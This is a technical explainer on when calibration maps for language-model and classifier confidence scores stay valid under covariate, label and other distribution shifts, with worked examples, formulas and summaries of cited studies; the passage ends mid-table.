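# How the type of distribution shift determines whether a confidence calibration map transfers

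## What is a calibration map, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

A language model can give each of its answers a score for how likely the answer is to be right. Developers use these scores to decide which answers to accept and which to send to a human, so it matters whether the scores behave like probabilities. Scores are calibrated if about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct, about 60% of those with a score of 0.6, and so on for every score that occurs. Raw scores are often far from calibrated. The usual remedy is a calibration map, or calibrator, which is a function that turns each raw score into a probability of being correct. A developer fits it after the model's training, on answers already marked right or wrong. Meteorologists first studied calibration to assess rain forecasts, according to *Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas,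 2020).

The developer fits the map in one setting, the source, and uses it in another, the target, where marked answers are scarce or absent. Whether the map still gives the right probabilities in the target depends on how the two settings differ.

### Scores, counts and calibration error

X is the input (the question together with the answer), S is the score, and C is correctness, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When the answer is a choice among classes, such as a diagnosis, Y is the true class.

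Scores come from several sources. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each. In a study of mathematics questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) averaged these probabilities over either the whole response or the final answer alone. They also tried asking the model whether its own answer was true and comparing the probabilities of the words "True" and "False". When token probabilities are unavailable, one can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked eleven small models for an answer letter and a whole-number confidence, then divided the number by 100. The score may also come from a second model acting as a judge. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to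 Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested judges that read a question, a candidate answer and a reference answer, then output a number between 0 and 1 for the candidate's correctness.

Counting shows what calibration requires. Take two invented models, A and B, that each answer 500 questions and happen to produce the same scores equally often:

| Score | Answers | Correct, model A | Correct, model B |
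|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100 | 60 (60%) | 40 (40%) |
| 0.8 | 200 | 160 (80%) | 120 (60%) |
| 0.9 | 200 | 180 (90%) | 150 (75%) |

Model A is calibrated. Model B is overconfident, since only 120 of its 200 answers scored 0.8 are right. The percentages in each column are the model's reliability function, P(C=1 | S=s), which is the true rate of correct answers at each score.

Calibration error is the average absolute gap between the map's output and the true rate of correct answers at that output, E[ |P(C=1 | g(S)) − g(S)| ], where g is the map. For raw scores, g(S) = S. Model B has gaps of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.15, which average to 0.18 when each is weighted by its number of answers. Real scores take many values, with few answers at each, so practitioners usually sort them into bins and compare the average score with the share correct in each bin. The result is called expected calibration error.

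Low calibration error is a much weaker property than pointwise correctness, which requires the predicted probability to equal P(C=1 | X) for each input X. A function that returns 0.8 for all of model A's answers has no calibration error, since 80% of them are right. Gupta and colleagues point out more generally that always predicting the base rate, the overall share of correct answers, is perfectly calibrated. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) notes that overconfidence on some inputs and underconfidence on others can cancel out within a bin, making a system appear well calibrated.

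### Formulas for the common maps

Two of the standard maps work on the log-odds scale. The function logit(s) = ln(s/(1−s)) converts a probability to the logarithm of its odds, and σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)) converts it back.

Temperature scaling has a single parameter T > 0:

g(s) = σ(logit(s)/T)

A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes scores towards 0 or 1. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.8 becomes 0.67. The method is popular today because *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that a single temperature was often enough to calibrate the image and text classifiers of the day.

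Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged and cannot move any other score across it. For model B, T = 2 gives exactly the right value at 0.9, but it turns 0.6 into 0.55, and no temperature can bring that score down to the true rate of 0.40. More generally, Shen proves that if all raw scores lie above one half while accuracy lies below it, calibration error must exceed the distance from accuracy to one half. In that study, the best temperature was at the edge of the search range for eight of 22 pairs of model and task.

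Platt scaling adds a second parameter, which removes the obstacle:

g(s) = σ(a·logit(s) + b)

The slope a stretches or compresses the log-odds, and the bias b shifts them all by the same amount. For model B, a = 0.84 and b = −0.75 turn 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 into 0.40, 0.60 and 0.75, matching the table. The gain can be large on real data too. On ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, the small open model Gemma3-1B had a calibration error of 0.687 before any correction. Shen reduced it to 0.262 with temperature scaling and to 0.030 with Platt scaling.

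The other two common maps have no fixed formula. Isotonic regression fits the best step function that never decreases as the score rises. Histogram binning divides the range of scores into intervals and replaces each score with the share of answers in its interval that were correct.

### Ranking and calibration

Many evaluations of confidence scores report a different quantity, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, and 0.5 means the score ranks them no better than chance.

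AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which a strictly increasing map preserves, so AUROC is the same before and after the map. Afrin and Shihab give a short proof of this, as does Shen. For example, Platt scaling reduces Model B's calibration error from 0.18 to nearly zero but leaves its AUROC at 0.64. AUROC also stays the same when a developer reuses a Platt map with a positive slope in a setting where its probabilities are badly wrong, so a check of AUROC alone will miss the failure.

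A model can also be fairly well calibrated when its confidence scores separate correct from incorrect answers hardly better than chance. Gemma3-12B, a larger relative of the model above, answered 89.2% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly with an AUROC of 0.509, yet its calibration error after Platt scaling was only 0.051. Its calibrated scores carried little information beyond the base rate.

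Isotonic regression is the main exception, because its flat steps turn different scores into ties. In Shen's data, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3. A Platt map can also make different scores nearly tie when its slope is almost zero, as it was in about a fifth of the source fits that Afrin and Shihab constrained to have a nonnegative slope.

### The condition for transfer

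Suppose source labels are so plentiful, and the map so flexible, that g(s) equals the source's reliability function exactly. On the target, the output g(s) is right only if the same share of answers is correct there at score s. A calibration map therefore transfers when

P_target(C=1 | S=s) = P_source(C=1 | S=s) for every score s that occurs in the target.

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) prove a version of this for any collection of settings in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*. If each output of a classifier corresponds to the same true rate in every setting, one function g calibrates the classifier in all of them, and any classifier that is calibrated in all of them must have this property. In their example, a classifier gives a group of patients a 0.9 probability of illness, but the true rate is 0.85 in one hospital and 0.95 in another. A map returns only one number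 for 0.9, so it can't be right in both hospitals.

Guo and colleagues did not need such a condition because they assumed that the fitting and test data came from the same distribution. Calibration is always relative to a particular distribution, and Moreo (2025) uses this point in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* to explain why a calibrated classifier is unlikely to stay calibrated on a different one.

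The condition doesn't restrict how often each score occurs. Suppose model B moves to harder questions and gives 400 of its 500 answers a score of 0.6, 60 a score of 0.8 and 40 a score of 0.9, with the same rate of correct answers at each score as before. Its accuracy falls from 62% to 45%, but the Platt map remains as good as it was. Calibration can also fail when the scores and accuracy stay the same. Afrin and Shihab construct a source where half the scores are 1/4 and half are 3/4, all of them calibrated, and a target with the same scores but with the true rates swapped. Accuracy is one half in both, but calibration error rises from 0 to 1/2.

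Real maps fit imperfectly, so the mix of scores has a small effect on their average error. Temperature scaling with T = 2 leaves model B with an average error of about 0.06, mostly from the answers at 0.6. If the target contained only those answers, the error would be 0.15, even with the same reliability function. The increase comes from a poor fit at 0.6 that was already detectable in the source. For scores that never occurred in the source, the Platt formula still produces a probability, but there are no labelled examples to support it.

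A map that merges scores can keep a calibration error of zero even when the reliability function changes. For example, suppose histogram binning puts 0.78 and 0.82 in the same interval. If the true rate rises at one score and falls at the other, the interval's average may stay the same, in which case the calibration error is still zero. This can't happen with a strictly increasing map, because it keeps different scores separate.

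### Four kinds of distribution shift

Researchers classify distribution shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes changes between source and target. The outcome may be the true class Y or correctness C. The joint distribution factors as P(X)·P(outcome | X) or as P(outcome)·P(X | outcome), and each kind of shift holds some factor fixed.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(outcome | X) stays the same. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, give the example of a program that tracks the share of favourable tweets about a politician. When Twitter doubled the maximum length of a tweet in 2017, the inputs changed, but length in itself did not affect how likely a tweet was to be favourable.

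Label shift is a change in P(outcome) with P(X | outcome) fixed. For example, a model that predicts a disease from patient data may be used in another region or season, where the disease is more common but the people who have it look the same in the data. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) use this example to motivate *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*.

Under subpopulation shift, the proportions of groups change but the distribution within each group stays the same. For example, a homework service might gain university students and lose schoolchildren, while each group still asks the same sorts of questions and receives correct answers at the same rate.

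Concept shift is a change in P(outcome | X) itself. For example, when an election changes who holds an office, the old answer to the same question about who holds it becomes wrong.

These definitions describe distributions, and a single event can satisfy more than one. González and colleagues give the example of two classes whose inputs never overlap, so the input determines the class. If one class becomes more frequent, the event is label shift because P(X | Y) is unchanged, and it is also covariate shift because P(Y | X) is unchanged. When the input leaves the class uncertain, label shift ordinarily does alter P(Y | X). A given fever is more likely to be due to influenza during an outbreak than in midsummer, even if influenza causes the same fevers all year.

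The type of shift can also depend on how the classes are defined. Ecologists who count plankton often group many species into a few broad classes. González and colleagues treat an increase in one species as a local form of covariate shift, and they point out that it would be label shift if each species were its own class. It also fits the definition of subpopulation shift, with species as the groups.

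### The score function and the view from the scores

All four definitions implicitly assume that the score is the same function of the input, S = f(X), in both settings. Afrin and Shihab make this an explicit condition of their result on covariate shift, and they include any random seed the judge uses in X. A new model version or a reworded prompt changes f, so the reliability function can change even if the questions and facts stay the same.

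Two versions of a model can need very different calibration maps. In Shen's measurements, the median stated confidence lay between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on every task, but accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 33.7% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 91.8% for the largest. A map that corrects the smallest model's scores would make the largest model's far too low. The prompt's wording can also matter. When Afrin and Shihab paraphrased their judges' prompt without changing its meaning, the share of responses with no readable number varied from 2% to 11%, and their procedure scored each of those responses 0.5.

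The usual definitions of distribution shift are stated in terms of the inputs X, but the calibration map takes only the score S and is fitted only to pairs of S and C. So even when f is fixed, one kind of shift in the inputs can appear as another kind in the scores.

Under label shift, the inputs within each outcome keep their distribution, so anything computed from them, including the score, does too. Moreo derives this from the definition of label shift. But it applies to the outcome whose frequency changed, which here is the true class, and not necessarily to whether the model's answer is correct. Suppose a diagnostic model is right more often about healthy patients than about sick ones, even at equal scores. When the disease spreads, the true classes undergo label shift, but the correct answers now contain a different mix of sick and healthy patients, and their scores may be distributed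 differently. An odds correction based on the base rate of correct answers would then rely on the false assumption that label shift also holds for correctness.

Covariate shift has no such guarantee. The rate of correct answers at a score is an average over all the inputs that receive it:

P(C=1 | S=s) = E[ P(C=1 | X) | S=s ]

Covariate shift leaves each P(C=1 | X) unchanged, but it can change the mix of inputs that share a score, for instance by adding more of the hard questions that score 0.8. P(C=1 | S) then changes, which looks the same as concept shift to anyone who sees only scores and correctness. For this reason, when Gupta and colleagues use source data to estimate the target's rate of correct outcomes within a bin, they weight each example by how common its input is in the target relative to the source, even though they assume P(outcome | X) is fixed.

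## Does a calibration map survive when only the mix of inputs changes?

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the chance of a correct answer on any particular input stays the same. A calibration map fitted in the source can still be wrong in the target, because it gives only an average over all the inputs that share a score, and that average depends on the mix. The map would transfer if its outputs were correct for each individual input. As Pampari and Ermon point out in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020), a classifier that had learned the true relationship between inputs and outcomes would be calibrated in both settings.

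Suppose two types of question, A and B, both get a score of 0.7. The model answers A correctly 90% of the time and B 50% of the time. In a source with equal numbers of each, the share of correct answers is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70, so the score is already calibrated and the best map leaves it unchanged. In the target, the model's accuracy on each type is the same, but only 10% of the questions are type A. The share of correct answers falls to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54, while the map still outputs 0.70.

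The map can be overconfident or underconfident, depending on the mix. In a target where 90% of the questions are type A, the true rate is 0.86 and the map is underconfident. No mix of A and B can push the rate below 0.5 or above 0.9, so the possible calibration error depends on how much the true rate varies among inputs with the same score.

### The exact condition

The probability of a correct answer on input x is η(x) = P(C=1 | X=x), and the importance weight of x is w(x) = P_target(x)/P_source(x). In the example, A falls from 50% to 10% of the questions, so its weight is 0.2. B rises from 50% to 90%, so its weight is 1.8.

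Now take only the inputs with score s. To turn the source mix into the target mix, multiply the share of each input by its weight, then divide by the average weight so that the shares add up to one:

P_target(x | s) = w(x)·P_source(x | s) / E[w | s]

All expectations here are over the source. Covariate shift leaves η unchanged, so averaging η over the new mix gives the target's rate of correct answers at that score:

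P_target(C=1 | s) = E[wη | s] / E[w | s]

The source's rate is E[η | s]. Subtracting it leaves

P_target(C=1 | s) − P_source(C=1 | s) = Cov(w, η | s) / E[w | s]

A map that matches the source's reliability function therefore transfers at score s exactly when w and η are uncorrelated among the source inputs with that score. In the example, the covariance is 0.54 − 0.70 = −0.16 and the average weight is 1, which gives the error found above. The covariance is negative because the questions that became more common are the ones the model gets wrong more often.

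The denominator E[w | s] is the ratio of the score's frequency in the target to its frequency in the source. If questions with a score of 0.7 became twice as frequent, the weights of A and B would double to 0.4 and 3.6, and the rate would still be 0.54. A change in score frequencies alone therefore doesn't invalidate the calibration map.

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove an equivalent condition: the average of η over the inputs with a given score must be equal in the source and the target. They emphasise that this is much weaker than requiring equal input distributions. Earlier work on calibration under covariate shift mostly tried to align the two distributions as a whole.

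The covariance of η and w cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations, so the rate at a score can move by at most that product divided by the average weight. For A and B this bound is 0.2 × 0.8 / 1 = 0.16, which is the size of the change in the example.

Uninformative scores are especially vulnerable to a change in the mix of inputs, because most of the variation in η is among inputs with similar scores. For example, Gemma3-12B's calibrated scores on ARC-Challenge stayed near its accuracy of 89%. If the same map were applied to questions on which the model's accuracy was 70%, it would overstate accuracy by about 19 percentage points.

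### Two safe cases

The covariance is zero whenever one of the two quantities is constant among the inputs with a given score.

η is constant when the score captures everything about the input that matters for correctness, so that P(C=1 | X) = P(C=1 | S). Questions with a score of 0.7 are then all equally likely to get a correct answer, and no change in their mix can alter the rate. Dong and colleagues give an example with a single number x as the input, where the source is a bell curve centred at −0.5 and the target is one centred at 0.5. The score is 1 − 0.25x² and the true probability is 1 − 0.5|x|, for x between −2 and 2. A score of 0.75 comes from x = 1 or x = −1, and the true probability is 0.5 for both. The shift makes x = 1 much more common relative to x = −1, but a map that turns 0.75 into 0.5 stays right. The symmetry of the score alone would not be enough. If the true probability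 were higher at 1 than at −1, the two inputs would behave like A and B.

This is also the only case in which a map stays calibrated under every possible shift in the mix. If η varies at all among inputs with the same score, some target contains more of the inputs with high η, and the map is too low there. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, proves more generally that a summary of the inputs preserves covariate shift only if it is sufficient, meaning that the full input adds nothing to it for predicting the class. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) similarly links invariance across all targets covered by the source to a conditional independence that follows from sufficiency. Sufficiency is a strong requirement for a confidence score, which compresses a whole question and answer into one number. Multicalibration, which requires calibration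 within many groups of inputs at once, partly addresses this by separating groups such as A and B.

w is constant within each score when the shift depends on the score alone. Suppose a company starts sending all answers with scores below 0.6 to human staff, and the remaining answers go straight to customers. The customers see a different distribution of scores, but the mix of questions at 0.7 is the same as before. The map transfers even though η varies. Few shifts have this form unless someone selects examples by their score. New users or new topics change the questions themselves, and the score function has no influence on which ones arrive.

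The covariance can also be zero by coincidence. Suppose three equally common types of question share a score and have true rates of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. If the middle type grows from a third to two thirds of the questions and the other two shrink equally, the average stays at 0.7. The whole map would transfer in this way only if the coincidence recurred at every score.

### Maps too narrow for the true curve

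So far the map has matched the source's reliability function exactly. A map with one or two parameters often cannot, so fitting it gives the best compromise for the scores that are common in the source. The best compromise may be different for another mix of scores, even when the reliability function is the same.

No single temperature fits Model B from the previous section at every score, so the best temperature depends on the mix of scores. Developers usually choose the temperature that minimises log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the map gave to what actually happened. By this measure, the best temperature is about 2.4 for the original mix and about 6.6 for the harder questions, most of which scored 0.6.

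| | Average error on original mix | Average error on harder mix |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2.4 (best for original mix) | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Temperature 6.6 (best for harder mix) | – | 0.11 |
| Platt scaling | near 0 | near 0 |

Refitting the temperature barely helps, because no temperature maps a score of 0.6 to its true rate. Platt scaling can match the true rates at all three scores, so either mix gives nearly the same parameters. Isotonic regression has a similar problem to temperature scaling wherever the true rate falls as the score rises, because its map can't decrease. Histogram binning has a milder version of this problem, because each bin's average depends on which scores in the bin are common.

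A family of maps is misspecified if it does not contain the true calibration curve. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) cites several theoretical comparisons of ordinary and weighted fitting for correct and misspecified models, and warns that weighting can be unstable when data are limited. An easier check for a developer is to fit a more flexible map to the source data. If it fits much better than the current map, the current map's parameters depend partly on the source's mix of scores.

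### Inputs missing from the source

The formula for the target's rate uses the ratio P_target(x)/P_source(x), which has no finite value for an input that never occurs in the source. Suppose a third type of question, D, also scores 0.7 but appears only in the target, where it makes up 20% of the questions at that score. The other 80% are the same equal mix of A and B as before. The target's rate is then 0.8 × 0.70 plus 0.2 times the unknown rate for D. This total could be anything from 0.56 to 0.76, and more source labels would not narrow the range.

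The definition of covariate shift doesn't help with D either, because it requires P(C=1 | X) to be the same in both settings and the source has no value for D. A developer who applies the old map to D assumes that D resembles the familiar questions with the same score.

When inputs receive scores in a range that the calibration data didn't cover, histogram binning has no outcomes to average. Platt scaling and temperature scaling still output a probability, but no data in that range support it.

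### Correcting the map with importance weights

If the developer knows how the mix has changed, source labels are enough to correct the map. The method is importance weighting, and it rests on a short identity. Let ℓ(x, c) be any quantity that depends on an input and whether its answer is correct, such as the loss used to fit a map. Then

E_target[ℓ(X, C)]
= Σ P_target(x)·P(c | x)·ℓ(x, c)
= Σ w(x)·P_source(x)·P(c | x)·ℓ(x, c)
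= E_source[w(X)·ℓ(X, C)]

where the sums run over all inputs x and both values of c. The second line uses the target's P(c | x), and the third replaces it with the source's, which covariate shift allows. Pampari and Ermon use this identity to adapt existing calibration methods: the developer fits the same kind of map to the same source labels, but counts each example w(x) times.

For example, 100 labelled source answers with a score of 0.7 might include 50 to type A questions, 45 of them correct, and 50 to type B questions, 25 of them correct. Weighting type A answers by 0.2 and type B answers by 1.8 gives a total of 45 × 0.2 + 25 × 1.8 = 54 for the correct answers and 50 × 0.2 + 50 × 1.8 = 100 for all answers. The weighted rate of correct answers is 0.54, which equals the target's true rate, and calculating it requires no target labels.

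The proof requires that P(C | X) is the same in both settings, that every input that occurs in the target also occurs in the source, and that the score function stays fixed. In practice, the developer must also estimate the weights well and have enough labelled examples where the weights are large. If B made up 1% of the source and 90% of the target, its weight would be 90, and in a sample of 100 labelled answers the estimate would depend on about one answer to a B question.

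Even moderate weights reduce the information in a sample. A common measure of what remains is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 100 answers above, it is 10,000/164, or about 61.

Gupta and colleagues turned the weighted average into a guarantee in 2020. They sort source examples into B bins of roughly equal size by score, and estimate the target's rate in each bin as the weighted share of positive outcomes. If the weights are known exactly and all lie between L and U, with L above zero, then with probability at least 1 − α every bin's estimate is within

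c·(U/L)²·√(B·ln(6B/α) / (2n))

of the truth, where n is the number of labelled source examples and c is a fixed constant. The theorem assumes nothing else about the distribution, apart from a minimum sample size. If the developer instead estimates the weights, by a method that converges to the true ones everywhere as unlabelled data accumulate, the error still goes to zero in the limit.

The factor (U/L)² makes this guarantee conservative. With weights of 0.2 and 1.8, the factor is 81. Since the error shrinks with the square root of n, the developer would need 81², or about 6,600, times as many labels to get the same bound as without a shift. Judging by the figure of 61, the actual loss of precision can be far smaller. The guarantee also applies only to binning. Gupta and colleagues prove that strictly increasing maps, such as Platt and temperature scaling, cannot have a guarantee of this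 kind for all distributions and score functions, even without a shift.

### Estimating the weights

A developer rarely knows the weights but often has plenty of unlabelled target inputs. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and outputs the correct probability q(x) that x came from the source, then the weight is w(x) = (1 − q(x))/q(x). A question of type A is five times as common in the source as in the target, so q is 5/6 and the weight is 0.2.

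Errors in this classifier carry over to the calibration map. Park and colleagues prove a bound that multiplies the classifier's excess squared error by (1 + U)⁴, where U is the largest possible weight. This factor is about 61 when U is 1.8 and 14,641 when U is 10.

The classifier also needs information that distinguishes A from B. If it used only the score, A and B would get the same weight, and the estimate at 0.7 would remain 0.70. Weights based only on the score can change how a narrow map balances its fit across different scores, but they can't correct the rate at any single score.

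Raw images or texts have so many dimensions that source and target may barely overlap, which makes the weights huge. A popular remedy, used by Park and colleagues and by Pampari and Ermon, is to estimate the weights from learned features chosen to make the two settings look similar. This makes the weights smaller, but if the features discard the difference between A and B, the weights can't correct for it. In the extreme case where the features have exactly the same distribution in both settings, every weight is 1 and weighting has no effect. Covariate shift in the full inputs also need not remain covariate shift in a reduced set of features, by Tasche's result. Pampari and Ermon acknowledge that their feature-based weights can reduce the bias of a source-fitted map without removing it.

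Weighting can work very well when the shift is controlled. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) tests it on conformal prediction, a method that outputs a range meant to contain the true outcome a chosen share of the time. On recorded robot movements, ranges with a 90% target contained the outcome 90.2% of the time without a shift, but only 55.0% under the strongest shift. Learned weights raised this to 90.9%, and exact weights raised it to 91.0%. These are coverage rates, not calibration-map errors, but the correction uses the same kind of reweighting.

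In a synthetic example from 2020, Pampari and Ermon used two Gaussian clouds of points in the plane, with different shapes, as the source and target. The probability that a point was positive depended only on its horizontal position. They trained a small neural network on a limited sample, so it learned this relationship imperfectly, and then calibrated it on the source with isotonic regression. Among points with a calibrated score between 0.7 and 0.8, 70–80% were positive in the source but nearly 100% in the target. When they repeated the fit with each source point weighted by the exact ratio of target to source density, the result was close to that of a map fitted with target labels.

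Their next experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs. In one case, the ratio of two kinds of object was 1:4 in the source and 4:1 in the target. Weighting reduced the calibration error of temperature scaling from 0.124 to 0.030, compared with 0.027 using target labels. They describe this as covariate shift, but they created it by changing the class frequencies, which makes it label shift, and they gave each photograph a weight of 4 or 1/4 according to its class. The shift is also covariate shift if each photograph's class is unambiguous.

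With estimated weights, the results were mixed. Pampari and Ermon fitted Platt scaling on photographs of office objects taken with a high-resolution camera and applied it to Amazon product images. Weighting cut the error from 0.278 to 0.060. In the opposite direction, it raised the error from 0.082 to 0.125, while the uncalibrated scores had an error of only 0.038. They suggest that the classifier used to estimate the weights had overfitted because the Amazon set was much larger than the camera set.

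A failure like this doesn't show which condition was violated. Afrin and Shihab, who studied weighting on language tasks, test its assumptions separately and don't conclude that P(C | X) changed just because one estimated correction fails.

### Calibration errors on shifted images

Recent measurements show that source-fitted maps can fail badly on new kinds of images. Dong and colleagues tested classifiers on handwritten and street-sign-like digits, on a collection called PACS that contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, with sketches of the same classes as the target. An appendix compares calibration errors in the source and target:

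| Source and target | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| Two digit collections to a third (MNIST) | 1.54% | 16.2% |
| PACS art, cartoons and sketches to photographs | 3.84% | 22.3% |
| ImageNet photographs to sketches | 1.47% | 55.8% |

For PACS and ImageNet, the numbers in these pairs also appear in the main results, with the same standard deviations but different descriptions. There, the low figures are target errors after calibration with target labels, and the high figures are target errors of uncalibrated classifiers. The two sets of descriptions can't both be right, so the appendix is weak evidence about how much error a particular map gains when it is transferred.

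In the paper's comparison of methods, temperature scaling without target labels left a calibration error of 20.9% on the PACS photographs and 53.7% on the ImageNet sketches, hardly better than no calibration. Calibration with target labels reduced these errors to 3.84% and 1.47%. The classifiers' scores could therefore be calibrated on the new images, but the correction fitted to the source data was wrong for them.

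Dong and colleagues change the classifier instead of the map. During training, an additional output estimates the class probabilities for each source and target input. A penalty pushes the classifier to assign scores so that the average estimate in each bin is the same for source and target inputs. This reduced the error to 6.87% on the PACS photographs and 12.9% on the ImageNet sketches. However, the additional output learns from source labels, and if its estimates are wrong for sketches, the averages can match while the true rates still differ.

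In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison. They trained 420 models on eight tasks using five training methods, and compared ten ways of calibrating the finished models. The tasks included mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides with different stains, chest X-rays from different sources, and photographs from new locations.

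Roschewitz and colleagues improved calibration most reliably by adding photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the calibration data and labelling them as equally likely to belong to every class. With a texture set about a tenth the size of the original calibration set, ordinary temperature scaling performed most consistently across the tasks, and at least as well as a more complex method designed for distribution shift. But for ensembles, which average the predictions of several models, adding textures often made calibration under shift worse.

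The texture images probably help because they penalise confident predictions, which raises the temperature. A higher temperature is useful when the model is overconfident on the target, as it was on the target of mostly B questions. It would worsen calibration on the target of mostly A questions, where the old map already gave confidences that were too low. Roschewitz and colleagues found that on five of the eight datasets, methods that improved calibration under shift tended to worsen it on data like the original.

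Training also affected calibration. Among models with no calibration map, those trained with a combination of two techniques that discourage extreme predictions had the lowest calibration error under shift on seven of the eight datasets. After calibration, no training method was consistently better than the standard one. Models that started from large pretrained networks were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, whichever map they used.

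Neither study establishes that its natural shifts are pure covariate shift. Dong and colleagues assume that P(Y | X) is the same in both settings but do not test this. The assumption means little for photographs and sketches, because almost no image could belong to both sets, and the failure may be due as much to missing inputs as to a changed mix. Roschewitz and colleagues set out to study realistic shifts, not to isolate one type. They list a change in class frequencies for four of their eight datasets, and for the others they do not check whether the same image would have the same label probabilities in both settings. For instance, specialists at another hospital might grade an identical scan differently. Pampari and Ermon's Gaussian data are less realistic, but they fixed P(Y | X) themselves, so the error in the target must come from the change in inputs.

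## Can a calibration map be corrected when the base rate changes?

Covariate shift can raise the true rate of correct answers at one score and lower it at another, depending on which inputs become more common. Under label shift in correctness, the proportions of correct and wrong answers change, but each group keeps its own distribution of scores. The old map's odds of correctness are then off by the same factor at every score, so a developer who knows the new base rate can correct the map without any target labels.

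### One constant for all the odds

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p). By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with score s is correct are

P(C=1 | s) / P(C=0 | s) = [P(s | C=1) / P(s | C=0)] × [P(C=1) / P(C=0)]

The first factor compares how often correct and wrong answers receive the score s, and label shift leaves it unchanged. The second factor is the odds of the base rate. Dividing the target's odds by the source's cancels the first factor, so the odds at every score change by the same constant:

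k = [π_target/(1−π_target)] / [π_source/(1−π_source)]

where π is the base rate of correct answers. Suppose accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The base odds fall from 4 to 1, so k = 1/4. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9 in the source and 2.25 in the target, which is a probability of 0.69. The same calculation turns 0.8 into 0.50.

The counts in the table below confirm this. At each score, the target has 5/8 as many correct answers as the source and 2.5 times as many wrong ones.

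| Score | Correct in source | Correct in target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 360 of 400 (90%) | 225 of 325 (69%) |
| 0.8 | 320 of 400 (80%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| 0.6 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 75 of 275 (27%) |
| All | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

The scores are calibrated in the source, but in the target they are too high by 0.28 on average. The average score falls only from 0.80 to 0.78, so a developer who monitored only that average would miss most of the fall in accuracy.

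Multiplying the odds by k adds ln k to the log-odds, which is −1.39 here. Platt scaling can make this shift exactly by changing the bias b and keeping the slope the same. Temperature scaling has no bias term, so it can't make the same shift at every confidence level. A temperature of 2.7 turns 0.9 into the correct 0.69, but it turns 0.6 into 0.54 when the true rate is 0.27. For isotonic regression and histogram binning, the developer can apply the odds formula to the map's outputs.

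The constant corrects only for the shift, so a map that was already wrong in the source will still be wrong afterwards. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) describes an offset for each class as the correction for label shift. In its experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs, it also rescales the log-probabilities because the classifier was miscalibrated even without a shift.

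The correction can also magnify small errors in the source map. With k = 1/4, an output of 0.91 where the true source rate is 0.90 becomes 0.717 instead of 0.692, so an error of one percentage point grows to about 2.4 points. At 0.6, a one-point error shrinks slightly. The map's precision at high scores therefore matters most when accuracy falls.

### Answer classes and correctness

Most research on label shift concerns the true class Y, such as a disease or the sentiment of a review, and not whether the model's answer is correct. Each class then has its own importance weight, w_y = P_target(Y=y)/P_source(Y=y), and Bayes' rule gives

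P_target(y | x) = w_y·P_source(y | x) / Σ_j w_j·P_source(j | x)

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) start from this formula to derive their corrections in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*. The formula requires the probability of every class, but a calibration map for confidence scores usually takes only the probability of the top class.

Suppose a sentiment classifier's source had equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative reviews, and two thirds of the target's reviews are negative, with the rest split equally. The weights are 2 for negative and 0.5 for each of the others. Three reviews with the same top confidence of 0.6 now need very different corrections:

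| Positive, neutral, negative in source | Original top class | Its probability in target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Positive | 0.46 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | Positive | 0.32 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | Negative | 0.86 |

For the second review, "negative" is now the most likely class, so the correction would also change the answer. A map on top confidence must return one number for all three reviews, and the best choice is the average rate of correct answers at confidence 0.6 in the target. If the developer has the true classes of the source examples, refitting the map with each example weighted by w_y gives this average, by the same argument as for importance weighting under covariate shift.

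It is tempting to skip the classes and multiply the odds of correctness by a constant. But, as with the diagnostic model in the first section, label shift in Y need not be label shift in C. Suppose a classifier gives each review either a high or a low score, with these results for every 100 reviews of each class:

| Score | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| High | 72 of 80 correct | 18 of 20 correct |
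| Low | 8 of 20 correct | 62 of 80 correct |

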